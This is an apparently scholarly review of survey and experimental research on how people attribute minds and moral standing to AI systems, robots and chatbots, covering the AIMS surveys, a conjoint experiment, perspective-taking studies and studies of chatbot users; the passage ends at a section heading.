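Roomba ranked low and Sophia ranked high in two separate surveys, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke of one set of pictures. Jennie's scores in the later survey suggest that people credit feelings to machines that look like pets as well as to those that look human. The earlier survey couldn't test this because none of its eight AIs resembled a pet.

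Jacobs and colleagues examined perceived mind, not moral standing, so their ranking cannot be used as a ranking of how wrong people think it is to harm each machine, as the case of Sophia and Replika shows. The study also predates the spread of chatbots based on large language models, so Alexa and Siri are its closest equivalents to ChatGPT.

Hwang and Won asked 36 US university students to rate and draw several of these technologies. The students gave Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant more agency and experience than a computer, but less than themselves. A voice therefore seems to lead people to see somewhat more mind in a device than in ordinary electronics, though 36 students are too few to estimate the difference well.

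### Moral concern for 11 kinds of AI

Ratings of named products can also reflect the products' reputations, prices and makers. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey partly avoids this by asking about general types of AI. AIMS is a series of surveys of US adults that began in 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), by Anthis and colleagues, describes it as the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI.

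Researchers asked 1,169 adults in April and May 2023 how much moral concern they had for 11 types of AI. Four existed only as software: virtual avatars, video game characters, "AI personal assistants" and "complex language algorithms". Five were robots: human-like companions, animal-like companions, human-like shop workers, cleaners and factory machines. The other two, exact digital copies of a human brain and of an animal, were imaginary.

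People gave the most concern to digital human brains and human-like robots, followed by digital animals and animal-like robots. Video game characters received the least. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that most pairs of types differed significantly. For example, human-like companion robots received more concern than AI personal assistants or complex language algorithms. This difference is in the same direction as the one between Sophia and ChatGPT or Alexa, in a different sample and without brand names.

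The digital human brain ranked near the top even though it has no body, so a face or limbs can't explain why people cared about it. They probably assumed that an exact copy of a human brain would think and feel like a person, which supports the idea that perceived mind matters. They may also have thought of it as human rather than as a machine. Either way, an AI without a body can still be given high moral standing if people have a strong enough reason to see a mind in it.

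People had about as much concern for machine-like cleaning robots as for virtual avatars, so here too a body without a lifelike form brought no advantage. Concern for animal-like companion robots did not differ from concern for human-like shop workers, which suggests that companionship can make up for a less human shape. Concern for personal assistants did not differ significantly from concern for digital copies of animals, so people do not seem to dismiss every program without a body.

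The differences between types of AI were highly reliable, but type accounted for only about 5% of the variation in moral concern. People's feelings about AI in general therefore predict their answers much better than whether the AI is a companion robot or a language program.

Pauketat and colleagues ran the first two rounds of the survey in 2021 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Moral concern rose significantly for animal-like companion robots, but the rise for complex language algorithms was not significant. People also came to think that AIs were better at analytical thought. ChatGPT therefore seems to have improved the public's opinion of what AI can do without clearly persuading people that language programs matter morally.

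### Belief that ChatGPT is sentient

The AIMS researchers also asked directly about sentience, which they defined as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. Ladak and colleagues, citing the survey, report that 10% of respondents believed ChatGPT is sentient and 20% believed at least some existing AI is.

ChatGPT's average experience rating is very low, but a small minority of people could still believe strongly that it has feelings. If one person in ten rated it 50 out of 100 and everyone else rated it 0, the average would be 5, about the same as Roomba's. In a country the size of the United States, such a minority could amount to millions of people.

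People may also separate what a chatbot understands from what it feels. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) ran an additional survey between May and July 2023, asking 1,099 adults to what extent large language models have each of 14 capacities. The answers fell into three groups. One included being rational, friendly and able to understand human values, another included seeking power and having one's own motives and goals, and having feelings and experiencing emotions formed the third.

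Someone can be impressed by a chatbot's reasoning, or worry that it wants power, without concluding that it can suffer. Gray and colleagues' single dimension of agency would have combined reasoning with wanting power. Separating reasoning from feeling could be useful for studying chatbots, since better conversation might change people's views on whether chatbots reason long before it changes their views on whether chatbots feel.

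The newest round of AIMS surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. Of these, 17% said sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% said they do not, and 38% were not sure. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report these figures in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, alongside those from a second sample. Their reason for recruiting the second sample is also relevant to the 26-entity survey.

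### Paid panels and short descriptions

The second sample was 1,510 people from Prolific, the website that Ladak and colleagues used. Both samples answered the same questions, so the researchers could check whether people on Prolific think about AI the same way the general public does. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

| Measure, late 2024 | National sample | Prolific sample |
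|---|---|---|
| Average moral concern for AI (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI does not exist yet | 45% | 64% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

People on Prolific had more contact with AI but less moral concern for it, even though people with more contact tended to show more concern within the samples. In the 26-entity survey, too, participants who were more familiar with AI gave it somewhat more moral standing. Something else about Prolific users must outweigh their greater familiarity. Pauketat and colleagues considered age, sex, income, politics and several other characteristics, but the factors in their model explained only 4.3% of the difference in moral concern, so researchers can't simply adjust a Prolific sample to match the country.

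The averages that Ladak and colleagues report may therefore be lower than those of the US public. A gap of 0.43 on a five-point scale is about a tenth of the scale's length. On a 100-point scale, a tenth is 10 points, which is more than half the distance between Roomba and Jennie. The ranking of the AIs is more reliable than the averages, because Sophia would still rank above ChatGPT if Prolific users rate every AI somewhat lower than the public does. How the AIs compare with an ant is less certain, because Prolific users, who were slightly more likely to be vegetarian, may also differ from the public in their concern for animals.

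All of these samples are American, and attitudes to AI vary between countries. Many participants had also never heard of Jennie, Wysa or Cicero, so nearly everything they knew about these AIs came from two sentences and a picture, and small choices of wording could have greatly affected their ratings. Jennie's description mentioned emotional support and realistic facial expressions, while Roomba's mentioned floor types. Both descriptions are accurate, but the gap in ratings might have been smaller if the survey had mentioned that owners give their Roombas names.

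A brief description probably puts chatbots at a particular disadvantage, because a picture of ChatGPT can show little of what makes it impressive, while a picture of Sophia shows the human-like face that sets it apart. In a later study that Ladak and colleagues mention, Jacobs and colleagues had people rate ChatGPT's agency and experience before and after seeing its replies to three short prompts, and both ratings went up. Regular users may therefore judge a chatbot quite differently from someone who has only read about it. Shen's experiment with Momo suggests that meeting a robot might raise its ratings too, so it is hard to say whether real contact would widen or narrow the gap.

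Another weakness is that so much of this evidence comes from one group. Ladak and Anthis work at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that runs the AIMS survey, and Ladak and colleagues list their co-author Wilks as a member of its advisory board. Wilks is also one of the three researchers behind the experiments on the pictured robot Drew. The group registered its plans in advance and published its data, which makes selective reporting less likely. But researchers tend to reuse their own definitions and wording, and two surveys that share these can agree for that reason rather than because of what the public thinks. The study by Jacobs and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, provides a partly independent check on the ratings of perceived mind. No comparable outside team has yet checked how Sophia, the chatbots and the voice assistants rank on moral standing.

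## Adult experiments on an AI's features and on taking its perspective

Sophia, ChatGPT and Alexa differ in so many ways that ratings of them cannot show which differences matter. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, avoided this problem by inventing AIs with randomly combined features. Participants thought it more wrong to harm an AI with a human-like body than one without a body, but the AI's emotional expression and moral judgment had larger effects. Reinecke and colleagues support their warning by citing an earlier paper from the same group on taking an artificial entity's perspective, but that paper does not compare types of AI.

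### How random profiles isolate one feature

Conjoint experiments are most common in marketing, where companies use them to learn which product features matter most to buyers. Ladak, Harris and Anthis ran one with 1,163 US adults from Prolific. They told participants that most people think it very wrong to harm a child but not very wrong to harm a rock, and that the survey would ask about "artificial beings". These could be robots, virtual copies of human brains or computer programs, and could exist now or in the future.

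Each participant then saw 13 pairs of AIs, described side by side in a table, and chose which of the two it would be more morally wrong to harm. The researchers tested 11 features, seven from earlier research and four that people in a pilot study had rated as especially important. To keep the task manageable, each participant saw seven of the 11 features, and these stayed the same for all 13 pairs.

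The descriptions covered only how the AIs behave. An AI might be described as expressing emotions "to a great extent", but never as having them, because some people believe that a machine cannot feel. Participants could decide for themselves what the behaviour meant.

The effect of a human-like body shows how the method works:

1. For each AI, a computer randomly chose no physical body, a robot-like body or a human-like body. It chose the levels of the other features separately.
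2. As a result, the AIs with human-like bodies were, on average, just as emotional, cooperative and intelligent as those without bodies.
3. The researchers calculated how often participants chose the AIs with human-like bodies as the more wrong to harm, and how often they chose the AIs without bodies.
4. The difference was 15.9 percentage points. Since the other features were balanced between the two groups, the difference must come from the description of the body.

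Statisticians call this difference an average marginal component effect because it averages over all the combinations of other features that participants saw. Participants in Ladak and colleagues' study judged 30,238 descriptions, and any given feature appeared in about 19,000 of them. One person's 13 choices tend to resemble each other, so the researchers allowed for this when they calculated the margins of error.

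### What each feature added

All 11 features had a statistically significant effect. The table shows how much more often participants chose an AI with each feature than one at the comparison level. Unless the table gives another comparison, the first column of figures is for "somewhat" and the second for "to a great extent", both compared with "not at all".

| Feature | Somewhat (points) | To a great extent (points) |
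|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Body, compared with none | 6.6 (robot-like) | 15.9 (human-like) |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |
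| Uses intelligence, compared with "somewhat" | – | 8.4 |

The eleventh feature was the AI's purpose. Participants chose an AI that worked for a business 9.9 points less often than one for social companionship, one that served as entertainment 11.5 points less often, and one that was the subject of scientific experiments 8.2 points less often.

Moral judgment and emotional expression had the largest effects, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. A human-like body, emotion recognition and cooperation formed a second group with smaller effects. The likely range for the human-like body was 13.5 to 18.4 points, entirely below the range of 19.8 to 24.4 for strong emotional expression.

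Much of the body's effect depended on its shape. A robot-like body added 6.6 points compared with having no body, and making the body human-like added another 9.3. This may help explain why Roomba scored so poorly in the survey of 26 entities despite having a body. A 2020 study by Lima and colleagues, reviewed by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, found that people were no more willing to grant rights to "robots" than to "AIs", perhaps because the word "robot" implies a body but not necessarily a human-like one.

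The experiment did not include an animal-like body, so it cannot explain the high ratings of the robot puppy Jennie. Küster and colleagues (2021) found that people thought it more wrong to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-shaped one, which suggests that something besides its animal shape raised Jennie's ratings. The experiment also provides little evidence about voice assistants, because its language feature did not distinguish speech from text and most differences between Alexa and ChatGPT in this list are matters of degree.

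### A humanoid robot against a sociable chatbot

The estimates can be added up to compare two imaginary AIs. One is a humanoid robot that greets visitors for a business and shows no emotion. The other is a chatbot that keeps people company and talks freely about its feelings. The table gives each AI a level on seven features, the number participants saw, with the points for that level in brackets.

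| Feature | Humanoid robot | Sociable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Human-like (15.9) | None (0) |
| Expresses emotions | Not at all (0) | To a great extent (22.1) |
| Recognises emotions | Somewhat (10.9) | To a great extent (18.4) |
| Cooperates with humans | To a great extent (17.6) | To a great extent (17.6) |
| Communicates in human language | Somewhat (7.0) | To a great extent (11.3) |
| Acts autonomously | To a great extent (10.6) | Somewhat (6.2) |
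| Purpose | Work for a business (−9.9) | Social companionship (0) |
| Total | 52.1 | 75.6 |

Only the difference between the totals is meaningful. It means that if each AI were paired with many randomly generated ones, participants should choose the chatbot about 23.5 percentage points more often than the robot. According to these estimates, people can care more about a program without a body than about a machine shaped like a person.

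The result depends heavily on emotional expression. If the robot expressed emotions as strongly as the chatbot, its total would rise to 74.2, almost equal to the chatbot's. If its purpose were also companionship, its total would rise to 84.1 and exceed the chatbot's. All else equal, a human-like body adds more (15.9) than expressing emotions "somewhat" (10.1) but less than expressing them "to a great extent" (22.1).

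Adding the effects in this way assumes that a feature has the same effect whatever it is combined with, which may be false. A human face could make an expression of fear more convincing, so that a body and emotions together would add more than 38 points. Or the combination could be creepy, as Gray and Wegner's work on human-looking robots suggests, and add less. The published estimates average over all combinations, including unlikely ones such as an AI that recognises emotions perfectly but cannot use language.

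Adding the features' effects also becomes inaccurate at the extremes. People can't choose an AI more than 100% of the time, so once they choose it in nearly every comparison, another attractive feature has to add less than the first did. The example with 23.5 points is far enough from that limit, but a sum over all 11 features would not be.

Assigning these levels to real products also assumes that users would perceive the features as participants did. Participants had to accept that an AI "expresses emotions" because it was listed in the table. A person using a real chatbot might regard its words of sadness as imitation and treat it as if it expressed no emotion. A human-like body is harder to dismiss, since anyone can see whether a machine has one. The estimates may therefore overstate the moral standing people give chatbots relative to humanoid robots.

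### What an average choice can hide

Participants had to choose one AI from each of 13 pairs, even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either. The estimates therefore show which AIs people rank higher, not how much moral standing they grant them, and are compatible with the finding that people rate every existing AI below an ant.

An average effect can also come from very different groups of people. For features with three levels, the computer drew each pair of levels from a shuffled list containing every level twice, so the two AIs had the same body type in one pair in five. Participants who always chose the AI with the more human-like body, and decided by other features when the bodies matched, would choose AIs with a human-like body about 90% of the time and AIs without a body about 10% of the time, a difference of 80 points.

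If a fifth of participants behaved like this and the rest ignored bodies completely, the average effect would be 16 points, almost exactly what Ladak and colleagues found. The same average would result if everyone cared about bodies a little, so we can't conclude from it that most people care about an AI's body.

All the participants came from Prolific, whose users may weigh the features differently than the US public does. For example, they may be less impressed by fluent language because more of them have talked to a chatbot.

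### Body, mind or good intentions

The conjoint experiment is the best evidence so far that a human-like body affects adults' judgments independently of how an AI behaves, but it is weaker evidence that the body matters independently of perceived mind. Ladak and colleagues doubt that the body had its effect by making the AIs seem to have minds, because the descriptions already covered emotional expression and other signs of a mind, so people had less need to infer these from a body.

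Each participant saw only seven features, so about 40% of those who read about the AIs' bodies read nothing about whether the AIs expressed emotions. These participants could easily have assumed that an AI with a human-like body had feelings. The researchers did not ask participants how much they thought each AI could feel, which would have tested this directly. The researchers' argument would be stronger if the body mattered just as much to participants who also read about emotional expression.

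Ladak and colleagues' other explanation is that people are biased towards whatever resembles humans. On this view, people would favour an AI with a human-like body even if they were sure it felt no more than an AI without one. The word "harm" may also have made people think of different acts for an AI they could hit and one they could only delete.

The researchers group four of the five strongest features as "prosocial": acting on moral judgments, cooperating, recognising emotions and expressing them. They suggest that people see AI as a threat to their resources, identity and even survival, and so feel the most moral concern for AIs with good intentions. This could also help explain why Cicero, which deceives other players in a board game, scored lower on moral standing than the chatbots in the survey of 26 entities.

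It is doubtful whether emotional expression belongs in this group, because an AI can also express hostile emotions such as rage, and the description did not specify which emotions the AI expressed. The feature fits at least as well with Gray and colleagues' idea that people care about beings that seem able to feel. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing an AI that expresses sadness with one that expresses contempt. If good intentions drive people's judgments, only the AI that expresses sadness should gain moral standing.

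The effect of moral judgment is harder to explain with Gray and colleagues' account, which linked moral standing to experience but counted morality as part of agency. Acting on judgments about right and wrong raised an AI's moral standing at least as much as expressing emotions did. Perhaps participants thought it worse to harm someone good than someone indifferent to right and wrong.

Good behaviour might also lead people to see more feeling in a machine. Swiderska and Küster (2020) found that people thought robots with benevolent intentions were more capable of feeling than robots with neutral or malevolent ones. If so, judging a machine's behaviour to be good would raise its moral standing through perceived experience, and the conflict with Gray and colleagues would be smaller than it looks.

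Intelligence, also part of agency, had no "not at all" level, because an AI without any intelligence could hardly do the other things on the list. Its 8.4 points therefore cover only the step from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" and understate its importance. The same step made a difference of 7.7 points for cooperation and 12.0 for emotional expression. Lee and colleagues (2019), however, found that people granted a robot more moral consideration if they read that it could feel, but not if they read that it could think and reflect.

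### Sacrificing a robot to save people

Participants don't have to sacrifice anything to say which of two AIs it would be more wrong to harm. In *Saving the robot or the human?* (Nijssen, Müller and colleagues, 2019), they had to weigh a robot against human lives, although only in an imaginary dilemma. They could save a group of injured people by putting one individual at risk. That individual was a human, a humanoid robot or a robot that was clearly a machine.

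Some participants first read a story about the individual. The story might present the robot as compassionate or as having its own perceptions, experiences and thoughts, according to *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from LMU, one of the universities involved. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), from Radboud University, adds that some descriptions included pain.

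Participants were less willing to sacrifice the robot the more human its description made it seem. According to LMU, many who read about the robot's emotional qualities were prepared to sacrifice the injured people to spare it. Markus Paulus, one of the researchers, said that attributing feelings to the robot mattered in particular, and concluded that participants had granted it "a certain moral status".

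His conclusion is reasonable but needs some care, because a story turns the robot into an individual while the injured people remain anonymous. Readers may have wanted to protect a character they had got to know, whether or not they believed it could suffer. Participants could also refuse to sacrifice the robot by doing nothing, and some people dislike causing harm even to prevent a greater one. That cannot explain why the stories made a difference, since the choice was the same with or without a story.

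Using two robots also lets researchers compare the effects of a robot's body and its described mind. *Feeling with a robot* (Schömbs, Klein and Roesler, 2023) reports that in a dilemma study with this design, a human-like description made participants less willing to sacrifice the individual, regardless of its appearance. Appearance seems to have mattered as well, since *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a 2021 literature review by Harris and Anthis, lists Nijssen and colleagues' experiment among those in which a human-like appearance increased moral consideration. The two findings are compatible because a story about feelings can increase concern for both kinds of robot, even if people already show more concern for the humanoid one.

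This agrees with the conjoint experiment, where emotional expression and a human-like body each had a separate effect. But both of Nijssen and colleagues' machines were robots with bodies, and participants never had to decide whether to sacrifice a chatbot. It therefore remains a guess that a story about feelings would protect a chatbot just as well.

Stories about robots do not always work, either. In their own experiment, Schömbs and colleagues had 180 people do an online task following instructions from a robot shown in video clips. The robot was either Pepper, which has a human-like shape, or Panda, an industrial robot arm. Half the participants read that the robot was called Charlie, was friendly and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends. The others read about its sensors and joints.

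After the task, participants could sign a petition for the robot, write in a guestbook for it or leave. Neither the robot's appearance nor its description had a significant effect on what they did or how much empathy they reported. Schömbs and colleagues also describe two experiments in which a humanising story did not lead people to give more money to repair a robot. In the first, participants gave more after a technical description.

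These results don't directly contradict Nijssen and colleagues. The text said that Charlie liked board games but didn't mention pain, and he wasn't about to suffer serious harm. The outcomes were empathy and donations, not moral standing, and 180 participants were enough to detect only a medium-sized effect. Still, the results suggest that an emotional description may have less effect when people are working with a machine than when they are only reading about it.

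### Taking the perspective of a pig

Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, varied what participants did rather than the AI. They tested whether trying to see things from the point of view of an animal or an artificial entity makes people care more about it.

Many experiments have found that this exercise, called perspective taking, improves attitudes towards groups of people, such as the elderly or other races. Typically, one group of participants imagines how someone feels and another tries to stay objective. However, the first group may end up more sympathetic than the second because the instruction to stay objective made the second group less sympathetic. McAuliffe and colleagues concluded in a 2020 meta-analysis that this accounts for most of the effect on empathy.

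Ladak and colleagues therefore divided their participants into three groups, which all read the same article but had different instructions:

- The perspective-taking group tried to imagine how the subject of the article felt and how its experiences had affected its life.
- The objective group tried to stay detached and not get caught up in the subject's feelings.
- The third group had no special instructions.

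In the first study, 271 US adults read about a pig that lived in a crowded shed until its slaughter. On a scale from 1 to 7, average concern for farmed pigs was then 5.12 among people told to take the pig's perspective, 4.93 among those told to stay objective and 4.72 among those given no instructions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The instructions also had no overall effect on concern for all farmed animals or on speciesism, a prejudice against animals because of their species.

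### Taking the perspective of a brain emulation

The second study involved 273 US adults, also recruited through Prolific, and concerned a hypothetical artificial entity called a whole brain emulation. This is a software model of a human brain, made by scanning the original in detail. Robin Hanson published a book in 2016 about a future society full of these emulations.

All participants first read about a future in which people create emulations and use them as workers. They then read an article about one emulation that worked in a factory. The unpleasant conditions there harmed it psychologically, and its makers eventually shut it down because it was obsolete. The instructions were the same as in the pig study.

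Participants rated how much moral concern they should show for emulations like the one in the article, from 1 ("none at all") to 7 ("a great deal"). The researchers also devised the Substratism Scale to measure moral attitudes towards all artificial beings.

The researchers define substratism as prejudice against an entity because of the material, or substrate, in which its mind exists. Their scale has six statements, such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", which they adapted from an existing speciesism scale. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, so a higher average means more substratism.

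A person might agree with such a statement because they think artificial beings cannot suffer, not because they are prejudiced about what those beings are made of. They would change their view if an artificial being could suffer. To isolate substratism, the statement would have to specify that the artificial being feels exactly what a human feels. Ladak and colleagues found that the six answers agreed closely with each other, but they say the scale needs further development.

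They measured two reactions that might connect perspective taking to moral concern. The first was empathic concern, the average of six emotions participants had felt while reading, such as compassion and tenderness. The second was self-other overlap, the sense that another being is close to oneself, which participants showed by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, ranging from barely overlapping to almost merged.

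| Average score (1–7) | Perspective taking | No instructions | Staying objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Substratism | 3.96 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Empathic concern | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Self-other overlap | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |

Perspective taking had no overall effect on either moral measure. Average concern for emulations was almost identical in the three groups (p = 0.91), and the small differences in substratism could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.58). Participants in the perspective-taking group reported focusing more on the emulation's feelings than the other two groups did, so participants had followed the instructions at least to some extent.

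### The indirect effects

An instruction can affect moral concern through one route even when it has no overall effect, because something else may cancel that influence out. To look for such indirect effects, the researchers estimated how much the instructions changed empathic concern and how strongly empathic concern was related to moral concern among people given the same instructions. They multiplied the two figures to get the indirect effect through empathic concern, and did the same for self-other overlap.

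Compared with instructions to take perspective, instructions to stay objective lowered moral concern for emulations by 0.07 through empathic concern and by 0.05 through self-other overlap, on a standardised scale. Both effects were small but statistically significant. The instructions had similar indirect effects on substratism (0.04 and 0.05), so they also affected attitudes towards artificial beings in general through empathic concern and self-other overlap.

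Among participants with equal empathic concern and self-other overlap, those who had tried to stay objective showed more moral concern for emulations, by 0.14, which offset the other two effects. The three figures sum to 0.02 (−0.07 − 0.05 + 0.14), which matches the reported overall effect of 0.03 apart from rounding.

Ladak and colleagues suggest that staying objective helped some participants reason that what a mind is made of is morally irrelevant. They present this as a possibility for further research, but there is a more mundane explanation. Someone who felt great compassion for the emulation despite trying to stay detached was probably sympathetic to AI already, while someone who felt the same compassion after trying hard to imagine its feelings may not have been. Comparing these two people would make objectivity look beneficial even if it had no benefit.

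The indirect effects are also less certain than the overall result. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not how much compassion participants felt, so people who felt more compassion may have differed in other ways too. When the researchers controlled for personal distress, the indirect effect on substratism through empathic concern was no longer significant. When they added further controls, the indirect effect on moral concern through self-other overlap was no longer significant either.

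None of the indirect effects was significant when the researchers compared perspective taking with no instructions, so the study offers little evidence that asking people to imagine an AI's feelings makes them more sympathetic than they would otherwise be. Ladak and colleagues speculate that an emulation may be too remote for the exercise to work. Participants rated the article about the emulation 2.5 out of 5 for believability on average, compared with 4.3 for the article about the pig.

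### Whether the 2023 paper supports the citation

The 2023 paper provides almost no support for Reinecke and colleagues' prediction about how children judge different technologies. All of its participants were adults. In the second study, they received different instructions but read the same article about a single artificial entity, an emulation. The researchers did not ask how much of a mind the emulation had.

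An emulation is also a poor stand-in for a humanoid robot, chatbot or voice assistant, because people may think of it as human, like the digital human brains in the AIMS survey. Someone could have strong views about an emulation in a factory and none about a chatbot, or the reverse.

The two measures of moral attitudes don't provide a comparison of technologies either, because one covered emulations, the other covered artificial beings as a whole, and their questions differed. The indirect effects on both could suggest that feelings about one artificial entity carry over to the rest, which would favour the view that people treat AI as a single category. But this evidence is also weak, because the same participants answered both sets of questions, and their earlier answers may have influenced their later ones.

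Ladak and colleagues' paper comes closest to supporting the claim it is cited for when it discusses other people's research. It mentions Nijssen and colleagues' finding that people are less likely to sacrifice robots with emotional capacities, and Zhao and Malle's (2022) finding that people take a robot's perspective more readily if it looks human. Both findings suggest that an AI's features affect how people respond to it, but someone making that claim should cite the original studies.

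Reinecke and colleagues' prediction may still be right. The conjoint experiment gives it much better support, at least for adults, because it shows that judgments of moral standing change with an AI's body and behaviour, and humanoid robots and chatbots differ in both. None of the studies described here is a comparable experiment with children, and the children who judged Nao and Alexa thought it about equally wrong to mistreat either.

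## How people who use chatbots judge them

People can judge a chatbot only by what it writes or says, but for many this seems to be enough to see at least a little mind in it. *Tool or conscious entity?* (McKenzie, 2024) quotes the psychologist Clara Colombatto, who found it "very surprising" that people attribute consciousness to something they have never seen.

Experiments suggest that even a few replies from a chatbot can make people see more of a mind in it. It is less clear whether conversation also makes people think a chatbot can be wronged, as having a body did for the robot Momo. Research on chatbot users has mostly measured perceived mind, not moral standing.

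### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

In mid-2023, Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 US adults on whether ChatGPT can have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations (*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, 2024). The sample roughly matched the US population in age and gender. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences").

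Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked the same question in July and August 2024 (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025). *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a similar survey in Poland.

| Survey | Participants | No consciousness | At least some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 US adults | 33% | 67% |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US adults | 43% | 57% |
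| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 people in Poland | 26% | 74% |

Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* said the first result showed that most people believe chatbots have conscious experiences "just like humans". The figures don't support this. The 67% includes anyone who chose 2 out of 100, which is almost the same as saying that ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experiences. In the 2024 survey, the average rating was 21.5 and the median was 6. Even those who chose more than 1 averaged only about 37.

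A rating of 20 is also ambiguous. One participant might choose it because ChatGPT seems slightly conscious, and another because they think it is probably not conscious at all but might be. Only 10% of Americans said ChatGPT was sentient when asked directly in the AIMS survey.

The share of Americans who saw some consciousness in ChatGPT fell by about 10 points in 13 months, even though OpenAI released better models during that time. The second survey also included a task in which participants received advice, but this is unlikely to explain the fall, because those who did the task first gave slightly higher consciousness ratings than the others. Two samples of a few hundred people can differ for many other reasons. Still, the surveys provide no evidence that the public sees more consciousness in chatbots simply because chatbots have become better at conversation. Both surveys predate the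 models people use today.

Participants in the 2024 survey also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities. It averaged 59 out of 100 on the ten that concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and 12 on the ten that concerned experience. The experience questions covered fear, guilt, happiness, hope and other states that don't obviously require a body. They left out hunger and physical pain, which many earlier studies had asked about. So questions about hunger and pain are not the only reason chatbots get low scores for experience.

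People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to rate it as more able to feel, the capacity that Gray and colleagues linked to moral standing. Consciousness ratings were less closely related to ratings of intelligence. Neither American survey asked whether mistreating ChatGPT would be wrong. In a separate experiment, however, leading people to think of an AI as sentient increased their moral consideration for it more than leading them to think of it as autonomous.

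People who rely on a chatbot don't necessarily believe that it can feel. In the advice task, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and let them change their own. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who thought it could feel more followed it slightly less often.

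### Before and after three replies

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone tested whether people see more of a mind in a chatbot once they know what it can do. Their preprint, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), appeared four months after ChatGPT's release. Ladak and colleagues report that participants rated ChatGPT's agency and experience higher after reading its replies to three short prompts, and that they rated its agency higher than its experience.

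The published version (2026) covers four experiments with models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read sample replies and others chatted with a model. Pazhoohi describes the results in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a Psychology Today article reposted on QOSHE. After reading the replies or chatting, people tended to see more agency in the chatbot and, in some experiments, more capacity for experience.

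Reading selected replies sometimes had a larger effect than having a live conversation. Pazhoohi suggests this happened because people who chatted with the model often asked it for facts, as they would a search engine, while the selected replies displayed humour and creativity. If he is right, the amount of contact matters less than its content. Someone who asks ChatGPT for spreadsheet formulas every day may see fewer signs of feeling than someone who spends one evening telling it about a divorce.

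The article reports the direction of these changes but not their size. People usually rate a chatbot's capacity for experience so low that the rating could double and still be far below an animal's. Participants who answer the same questions before and after a demonstration may also guess that the researchers expect a change and adjust their answers to fit.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's reflections on itself and expressions of emotion made it seem conscious more than its apparent knowledge did. This fits the conjoint experiment by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, where emotional expression was among the strongest features. But the same cue made a chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less so to others. For example, "I feel sad" may move one reader and seem fake to another, and an average would hide that difference.

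Exposure to language models may also change what people think is special about humans. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a doctoral thesis by Jacobs (2025), people who had seen what language models can do became less likely to regard agency and experience as uniquely human. They also rated their own agency and experience higher. If people give AI lower moral standing than animals because they think machines can't feel, contact with chatbots could weaken that belief without convincing them that any particular chatbot feels.

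### Five days of friendly conversation

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined longer contact with a chatbot than a few replies on a screen. Between March and June 2025, 52 people from a university in Singapore chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes on five consecutive evenings. They spent another five evenings writing a journal. They did the two activities in random order, with a two-day break in between.

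Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o and gave it a standard prompt that made its replies friendly. At the end of each week, they answered questions about AI.

| Average rating | After chatting | After journaling |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy of the technology (0–100) | 67.8 | 51.6 |
| How alive it seems (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| How human-like it seems (1–5) | 3.20 | 2.98 |
| How intelligent it seems (1–5) | 3.70 | 3.70 |

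The differences in empathy and in how alive the AI seemed were statistically significant, but the difference in human likeness was not (p = 0.078). Ho and colleagues conclude that users may come to see chatbots as separate living entities without thinking of them as human-like. This conclusion goes further than the figures support, because the differences in how alive and how human-like the AI seemed were similar in size (0.28 and 0.22 points). The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that friendly conversation affected only the first.

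The large difference in empathy should also be interpreted cautiously. One statement on the empathy scale was "The system understood my intentions". A person can agree because ChatGPT gave suitable replies and still think that it feels nothing.

The researchers took no ratings before the first week. About half of the participants also chatted first and journaled second, so any lasting effect of the conversations would have raised their ratings after journaling too and made the difference between chatting and journaling look smaller. However, friendly chats did not make people like or trust AI more, or feel more dependent on it. The questionnaire did not cover moral standing, and as little as 25 minutes of conversation is weak evidence about someone who has talked to Replika every night for two years.

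### Chatbots rated next to robots

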